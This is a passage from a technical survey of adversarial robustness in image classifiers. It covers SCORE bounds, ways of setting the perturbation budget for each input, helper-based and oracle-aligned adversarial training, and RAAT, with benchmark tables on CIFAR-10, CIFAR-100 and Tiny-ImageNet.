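$$R_{SCORE} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,q(x')\big)\Big].$$

A network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of 0, but its usual robust error is above 0 wherever the probabilities vary inside the ball.

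Training on SCORE directly would require knowing how the true probabilities change as the input moves. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this with generative models and found the estimates too noisy. They therefore replace the KL divergence with a distance *D* that satisfies the triangle inequality. Going from the truth at *x′* to the network's answer at *x′* by way of the truth at *x* cannot be shorter than going directly:

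$$D\big(p(x'),q(x')\big) \;\le\; D\big(p(x'),p(x)\big) + D\big(p(x),q(x')\big).$$

Taking the worst *x′* for each term and averaging over the inputs gives an upper bound, and the same inequality in a different order gives a lower one:

$$\big|R^D_{rob} - C\big| \;\le\; R^D_{SCORE} \;\le\; R^D_{rob} + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} D\big(p(x),p(x')\big)\Big].$$

The unknown probabilities at *x′* now appear only in *C*, which depends on the data, not the network. Lowering $R^D_{rob}$, which uses only the original labels, therefore lowers the upper bound on SCORE.

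Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.9, the worst altered version is a cat with probability 0.6, and the distance is the difference between the two probabilities, so *C* is 0.3. A network that outputs 0.9 for both images has a robust error of 0 but a SCORE of 0.3. A network that outputs 0.9 and 0.6 has a robust error of 0.3 and a SCORE of 0. If training reduces the robust error below *C*, the network's predictions are therefore smoother than the true probabilities. Pang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why adversarially trained networks can overfit late in training, though they do not consider the explanation conclusive.

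Training with plain distances worked poorly in practice, so Pang and colleagues extended the bound to functions such as the squared distance. They replaced the KL divergence in TRADES with the squared error and trained on a million synthetic images. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 contains photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Dataset, budget and network | KL divergence | Squared error |
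|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 | 85.97% / 60.73% | 88.61% / 61.04% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, WideResNet-70-16 | 86.94% / 63.58% | 89.01% / 63.35% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 | 90.24% / 77.37% | 91.52% / 77.89% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, WideResNet-70-16 | 60.46% / 33.49% | 65.56% / 33.05% |

Clean accuracy rose by 1.3 to 5.1 points, and robustness barely changed. Not all of the gain came from the new loss, because Pang and colleagues also gave robustness a low weight in these runs. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the squared error reached 86.64% clean accuracy with a robustness weight of 6 and 88.60% with a weight of 3, at nearly the same robustness.

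These results were near the top of RobustBench in early 2022, although a network trained on 100 million synthetic images already had 66.10% adversarial accuracy. The current CIFAR-10 leader's adversarial accuracy is about ten points higher than that of the best $\ell_\infty$ network in the table, and its clean accuracy is also higher.

The benchmark figures are ordinary adversarial accuracies. If one replaces probabilities with the most probable class, SCORE becomes the error-region definition. But Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable class stays the same throughout the ball. This makes the error-region and standard definitions equivalent, so they keep the usual test. Their results therefore cannot show whether the networks' predictions change when the correct class does. The upper bound would not show this either, because if most balls contained a complete change of class, *C*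 would be close to the largest value the distance can take, and the bound would hold for almost any network.

### Where the true label comes from

An obvious objection to these measures is that nobody knows the true label at most perturbed inputs. Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining robustness is a separate task from estimating it, and that the older definitions can still serve as approximations when the true label is unavailable, though they should not be mistaken for the goal. Gourdeau adds that her guarantees for learning from random examples do not require the algorithm to compute its own robust risk. Both replies are sound for theory, but neither provides a way to measure a network's robustness on photographs.

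Suggala and colleagues argue that the reference is often available in principle, because the people who label the dataset are also the standard for robustness. They propose either querying the reference during training or replacing it with a "teacher" network trained on plenty of labelled data. If the teacher is imperfect, the trained classifier stays close to the Bayes classifier when the weight λ is small, but moves towards the teacher, including its mistakes, when λ is large.

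The effect on measurement can be worse, because under Suggala and colleagues' definition every classifier has zero adversarial risk when it serves as its own reference. This includes the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which has 0% adversarial accuracy. Using a different network as the reference helps only if the two make different mistakes, because a perturbation that fools both is counted as a real change of class. An overly robust reference causes the opposite problem. Its label stays the same when the true class changes, so a classifier that correctly changes its label is penalized. The 1-NN classifier behind the Voronoi measure probably causes this problem on the altered MNIST images.

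Human labellers avoid most of these inherited errors, but they can judge only one image at a time, and the error-region definition covers every point in the ball. Human tests can reveal errors but can't rule them out, so, like attacks, they give only an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound would require a certificate that the prediction is constant in the ball and a separate reason to believe that the true class is constant there too.

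## Letting the perturbation budget vary from point to point

Nobody can supply the true label at every point of a ball. An easier remedy is to keep the original label and adjust the region in which a classifier must return it. The smallest perturbation that changes the class, ε\*(*x*), differs between inputs, so a single budget can be too large for some and needlessly small for others. SCORE, the measure of Pang and colleagues, instead keeps the ball fixed and lets the target change inside it.

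*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) illustrates the problem with four equally likely points in the plane. On the left, a class-A point at (−1, 0.9) lies just below a class-B point at (−1, 1.1). On the right, the class-A point is at (1, 0.9) and the class-B point is at (1, 2). A horizontal boundary at height 1 classifies all four correctly, and no perturbation smaller than 0.1 changes any of the predictions. But the boundary passes only 0.1 above the class-A point on the right, where a boundary midway between the two classes would leave a gap of 0.55.

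A test at a budget just below 0.1 cannot distinguish this boundary from a better one that rises to 1.45 on the right. A budget of 0.5 could distinguish them, but it puts the two left-hand points inside each other's perturbation balls. The best possible adversarial accuracy at that budget is 75%, and a classifier that reaches it must misclassify one of those two points even without an attack. The natural choice is a budget of just under 0.1 on the left and just under 0.55 on the right.

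### Regions that end halfway to the other class

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, turn this into a definition for two classes. Let $S_A$ be the set of possible inputs at which class A is more probable, and $S_B$ the set at which class B is. (They treat exact ties separately.) The neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier predicts the class of the closer set:

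$$g(x) = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } d(x,S_A) \le d(x,S_B),\\ B & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At inputs that can occur, this is the ordinary Bayes classifier. Elsewhere, where the distribution does not determine a class, it copies the Bayes prediction at the nearest possible input. The attacker's region around an input *x* in $S_A$ is

$$V(x) = \{x' : d(x,x') < d(x',S_B)\},$$

with the two sets exchanged for inputs in $S_B$. Kim and colleagues' Voronoi cells end halfway to any other data point, including those of the same class. These regions end halfway to the other class and do not shrink as the sample grows.

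No attack inside these regions can change the classifier's prediction. If *x′* is in *V*(*x*), its distance to $S_A$ is at most *d*(*x*, *x′*), which is smaller than its distance to $S_B$, so *g* predicts A at *x′* too. The classifier's accuracy under attack therefore equals its clean accuracy, which is the highest possible.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that no classifier with the same accuracy as *g* can be robust on strictly larger regions around every input at once. Another classifier can still be robust on larger regions around some inputs. With a class-A input at 0 and a class-B input at 1, *g* puts the boundary at 0.5. A boundary at 0.7 is equally accurate, but it protects the first input over a longer distance and the second over a shorter one. Dividing the gap equally, as the definition does, is reasonable but not the only choice.

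Computing the regions requires knowing which inputs can occur and which class is more probable at each. Some learning algorithms approach *g* without that knowledge. To make this precise, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri shrink the regions by a factor κ below 1:

$$V^\kappa(x) = \{x' : d(x,x') < \kappa\, d(x',S_B)\}.$$

In the example with inputs at 0 and 1, the region around 0 runs from −1 to 1/3 when κ = 1/2, and expands towards the whole line left of 0.5 as κ approaches 1. An algorithm is *neighbourhood consistent* if, for every κ below 1 and every distribution, its accuracy against attacks within these regions approaches the Bayes accuracy as the training set grows.

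A vote among the *k* nearest training points has this property if *k* grows faster than the logarithm of the number of training points *n*, but *k*/*n* shrinks to zero. Robustness again needs more neighbours than clean accuracy, because an attacker can look for a wrong vote anywhere in the region. If 30% of the points in part of the input space belong to B, then B wins about 5% of votes among 15 neighbours. 100,000 training points contain over 6,600 separate groups of 15, so B wins in about 330 of them. The number of groups grows with *n*, but the chance of a wrong vote falls exponentially with *k*, so wrong votes disappear if *k* grows faster than the logarithm of *n*.

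Kernel classifiers, which weight training points by their distance, are also neighbourhood consistent under certain conditions. Some histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and take a vote in each, are not neighbourhood consistent, even when their clean accuracy approaches the optimum. These results assume unlimited data and don't establish how closely a classifier trained on 50,000 photographs would match them.

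### A loss that follows the Bayes classifier

Chowdhury and Urner first ask how large a fixed budget can safely be. They extend the Bayes classifier to impossible inputs in the same nearest-set way, and define the margin rate Φ(*r*) as the share of inputs within *r* of its boundary. An attack of size *r* can add errors only on those inputs, so the Bayes classifier's robust error is at most its clean error plus Φ(*r*). The classifier with the lowest robust error also meets this bound, and its clean error is no higher than its robust error. If 2% of inputs are within *r* of the boundary, training for robustness at *r* therefore lowers clean accuracy to at most two percentage points below the Bayes classifier's.

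A budget slightly too large can cost far more. Chowdhury and Urner construct distributions on which the most robust classifier then disagrees with the Bayes classifier on half of all inputs. They conclude that the radius should depend on the input. Let $\mathcal{B}^f(x)$ be the largest ball around *x* in which a classifier *f* makes a single prediction, and let *g* again be the extended Bayes classifier. The adaptive robust loss is

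$$\ell_{ar}(f,x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[f(x)\neq y \;\text{ or }\; \mathcal{B}^{g}(x)\not\subseteq \mathcal{B}^{f}(x)\big].$$

To avoid adaptive loss, a classifier must be right at *x* and keep its prediction at least as far from *x* as *g* does. The second condition never adds an error for *g*, so its adaptive loss equals its clean error. As with Kim and Wang's sensible adversary, no other classifier can have a lower loss. Any classifier with the lowest adaptive loss therefore also has the best clean accuracy. This supports the claim in the title of the later version, Chowdhury and Urner (2022), *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

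The definition depends on *g*, so one cannot estimate the loss directly from a sample. Chowdhury and Urner replace the Bayes classifier's ball with one whose radius depends on the labelled data. Let ρ(*x*, *y*) be the distance from *x* to the nearest example with a different label. The classifier must predict *y* throughout the ball of radius *c*·ρ(*x*, *y*) around *x*. If *c* is at most 1/2, balls around points with different labels cannot overlap, because each radius is at most half the distance between the two points.

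For the four points above, *c* = 1/2 gives radii of 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. The horizontal boundary fails at the lower right-hand point, so its empirical loss is 25%, while the boundary that rises on the right has a loss of 0.

Chowdhury and Urner suggest checking whether a classifier is constant in a ball by testing points drawn at random from the ball. This is a weak test for images, since a network can pass it and still fail against PGD in the same ball.

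They also propose adding such random points to the training data, each with the same label as its original point, and prove that 1-NN trained on the enlarged dataset still approaches perfect clean accuracy if every input has one definite class. They conjecture the same for other learners. The number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy includes the factor $3^d d^{d/2}$ for *d* dimensions, which is about six billion for *d* = 10. Their experiments use small synthetic datasets chosen to illustrate the idea.

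### Radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10

With *c* = 1/2, the $\ell_\infty$ distances that Yang and colleagues measured give every MNIST test image a radius of at least 0.406. To get a perfect score on this measure, a classifier would therefore have to assign the original digit to every image whose class Tramèr and colleagues changed within a perturbation budget of 0.4.

The corresponding CIFAR-10 radius is at least 0.110, or 28/255. That is more than three times the usual budget and above the 25/255 at which Sharif and colleagues fooled people. So the adaptive measure would be stricter than the standard one on every image in these two datasets, and would give overly robust models a larger advantage.

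A smaller *c* would avoid this, but the data are not enough to choose it, because distances between labelled images put only a loose upper limit on ε\*(*x*). Even knowing the exact distribution might not help. If faintly redrawn digits never occur in it, each one falls in the region Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri define for the class of the nearest natural image, which may well be the digit's class before it was redrawn.

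### Training with a budget for each image

Training methods can vary the perturbation budget from image to image without changing the final test. A simple instance-adaptive rule raises an image's budget after an attack on that image fails and lowers it after an attack succeeds. Images near the decision boundary therefore get smaller perturbations than images far from it.

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) has a similar effect by stopping an attack once the network has misclassified the image a set number of times. This limit rises during training, so the attacks become stronger. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports that FAT had 84.36% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.14% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 81.12% and 48.58% for ordinary PGD training. FAT's clean accuracy was about three points higher, while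 its accuracy under attack was less than half a point lower.

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), from 2020, estimates each image's distance to the decision boundary, adapts the perturbation to that distance and tries to increase the distance. It leaves images that the network misclassifies unperturbed. Wang and colleagues collected results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where MMA had 60.60% clean and 18.40% adversarial accuracy, against 56.56% and 25.02% for their own PGD-trained network. MMA's clean accuracy was four points higher, but its adversarial accuracy at the standard budget was nearly seven points lower. The two results come from different training set-ups, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

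### Helper examples

Two ways to keep a network's decision boundary from moving too far are to reduce the perturbation and to specify explicitly where the prediction should change. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, and that this hurts accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that this excess affects more examples as the perturbation budget used in training grows, especially examples near the boundary.

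Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), starts with the usual perturbed image, which keeps its original label. It then continues in the same direction to a point beyond the budget and adds that point to training as a helper example, with a different label taken from an ordinarily trained network. Suppose an image of class A is at 0, the budget is 1, and the perturbation leads towards class B. Adversarial training requires the network to predict A up to 1 but may push the decision boundary out to 3. A helper example at 2 with the label B pulls the boundary back between 1 and 2.

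Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe the helpers as wrongly labelled, since the image at 2 may still show an A. Training with helpers therefore gives up some robustness beyond the budget to gain clean accuracy. It doesn't address real changes of class inside the budget, where the network still trains on the original label.

Their code page, *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (2022), gives 88.16% clean and 60.97% adversarial accuracy for a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with additional data. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, the same architecture trained with a million synthetic images reached 87.33% and 60.73%. Without additional data, a ResNet-18 trained with HAT reached 84.90% and 49.08%, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for Wang and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18.

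Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli say that HAT's gain in clean accuracy does not compromise robustness, and the CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with this. But in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 comparison, HAT's clean accuracy of 59.19% is 2.6 points higher than that of PGD training, while its adversarial accuracy of 23.75% is 1.3 points lower.

Helper examples may also be useful in combination with other methods. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on test images if training goes on too long, and the usual remedies reduce clean accuracy. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, report that adding helper examples to these remedies raises clean accuracy without lowering robustness, and takes little extra computation.

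### Oracle-aligned training at large budgets

Addepalli and colleagues consider the case where some perturbations inside the ball change the class and others of the same size do not. They divide the ball around *x* into an oracle-invariant set, in which people still see the original class, and an oracle-sensitive set, in which they do not. Ideally, a network would keep its prediction on the invariant set and match people's new label on the sensitive set. It could predict anything for images that people cannot classify.

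On CIFAR-10, they place the mixed range at about 16/255. In the results below, AWP is a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training, and Square Attack is the random-search attack from AutoAttack. Training existing methods at 16/255 instead of 8/255 changed the methods' results as follows.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Square Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
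| PGD | 81.12% → 64.93% | 48.58% → 46.21% | 26.47% → 32.25% |
| FAT | 84.36% → 75.27% | 48.14% → 47.34% | 25.07% → 29.47% |
| TRADES | 80.53% → 75.30% | 49.42% → 35.12% | 27.82% → 18.87% |
| AWP | 80.47% → 71.63% | 49.87% → 40.55% | 28.51% → 24.16% |

Clean accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points, and models trained with TRADES and AWP became less robust even at the budget used in training. Addepalli and colleagues blame conflicting labels. For example, the attack can make a frog look partly like a deer while the label stays "frog". This probably contributes, but it can't fully explain these losses. The balls around CIFAR-10 training images of different classes don't touch until their radius reaches about 27/255, so a network could in principle fit all the labels at 16/255.

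Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT), starts with small perturbations and gradually increases them to 16/255. It trains in the usual way up to 12/255, then alternates between two kinds of step.

One kind generates images that people should still recognise. The attack maximises the classification loss minus a penalty for visible change. The penalty uses LPIPS, a distance between the internal features that a network computes for two images, which agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS separated the two sets only when the network computing the features had been adversarially trained. In this step, the prediction for the perturbed image must match the prediction for the clean one.

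The other kind deals with images that may have changed class. The attack finds a perturbation $\hat\delta$ at a budget of at least 16/255, then cuts it back to the current budget to get $\tilde\delta$. The training loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\tilde\delta)\,\big\|\,\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) f(x+\hat\delta)\big).$$

The target is a mixture of the network's predictions at the clean image and at the heavily perturbed one. If the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.2 on the heavily perturbed one, then with α = 0.8 the target for "frog" is 0.76. This lets the network become less sure of "frog" as the image starts to look like a deer.

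Addepalli and colleagues report that OA-AT outperforms PGD training, TRADES and AWP at both 8/255 and 16/255. At 16/255 they rely on gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack, because gradient-based attacks on a robust network tend to produce images of another class. This is a sensible way to measure robustness on the invariant set, but they leave out the ideal goal of matching human labels on the sensitive set because labelling images by hand is expensive. The tests therefore do not show whether OA-AT reduces invariance errors.

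The training also uses the network's own prediction in place of the oracle, so it has no independent source for the new class. And it treats every perturbation up to 12/255 as harmless, although Bartoldson and colleagues found a few per cent of CIFAR-10 test images that most people misclassify after an attack at 8/255.

### Robust Alignment

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues published robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT), which combines per-image budgets with a new consistency term. As in their experiment with borderline images, RAAT uses a budget of 0.8/255 for correctly classified images if an attack of that size can change their predicted class, and the full 8/255 for the others.

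The consistency term uses two ordinary variations of the same image, such as different crops, and attacks both at the full budget. Write $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$ for the variations, $\dot x'$ and $\ddot x'$ for their attacked versions, and β for a random number between 0 and 1. Training pushes the network towards

$$f\big(\beta\dot x' + (1-\beta)\ddot x'\big) = \beta f(\dot x) + (1-\beta) f(\ddot x).$$

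If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on one crop and 0.7 on the other, the target for an equal blend of the attacked crops is 0.8. This is meant to make the network's internal representation change steadily with the image while the final label stays the same.

Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs. Cons-AT, an earlier method, trains a network to make similar predictions on attacked versions of two variations of the same image. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

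| Dataset and network | PGD | Cons-AT | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.42% / 47.72% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 86.90% / 50.83% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 60.84% / 27.74% | 59.89% / 27.81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.54% / 17.60% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
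| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79% / 20.00% | 50.12% / 20.64% | 49.32% / 21.30% |

In every case, RAAT raises adversarial accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points compared with PGD training, and it raises clean accuracy by up to two points. Its advantage over Cons-AT is smaller, and on the ResNet-18 it is mostly within the variation between runs.

Wang and colleagues also added their changes to ReBAT, a stronger method from 2023, and compared the result with RPAT. Two of the same researchers introduced RPAT in 2025, and it encourages predictions to change smoothly with the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, ReBAT has 82.09% clean and 50.72% adversarial accuracy, RPAT has 82.27% and 50.75%, and the modified ReBAT has 82.76% and 51.65%. On CIFAR-100, the modified ReBAT leads RPAT by about half a percentage point on both measures. PIAT, another 2025 method, averages the network's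 parameters across training epochs. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it reached 56.04% clean and 26.09% adversarial accuracy, so its adversarial accuracy there is slightly higher than RAAT's but its clean accuracy is lower.

In all the attacks in these comparisons, the original label counts as correct throughout the ball. Wang and colleagues did not test images whose true class had changed. A representation that follows the image more closely might help a network detect such a change, but the training target still rewards the old label, so detection could improve or get worse.

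### Who sets the budget

RAAT chooses images based on the network rather than the true classes. CIFAR-10 training images are at least 54/255 from any image of another class, so an image whose predicted class changes at 0.8/255 is not close to another class in the data, and the network's boundary is misplaced. Training gently on such images is legitimate if it works, and Wang and colleagues still test every image at 8/255.

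Using the same rule in the test would hide the weakness. Suppose a network withstands perturbations of 8/255 on half of its test images and only 1/255 on the other half. Its standard adversarial accuracy at 8/255 is 50%. If its developers set each image's budget to what the network can withstand, the score rises to 100% without any change to the network. Varying budgets must therefore come from the data or from people, and they must be the same for every classifier. The definitions of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri and of Chowdhury and Urner meet this requirement, because neither depends on the classifier under test.

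Even then, faulty data can hide real errors. For the SVHN image that appears twice with different labels, the distance to the nearest example with another label is zero, so the empirical adaptive loss tests no perturbations of it. A mislabelled near-duplicate has almost the same effect.

An attacker has no reason to stay within the radius. If an image is 4/255 from an example of another class, *c* = 1/2 gives it a radius of 2/255. An attacker who can change pixels by up to 8/255 may find a misclassified image at 3/255 that people still recognise easily. The standard score counts this error, but the adaptive score does not. A small radius may be a fair test of the classifier, but it doesn't measure how safe the image is from someone who can make larger changes.
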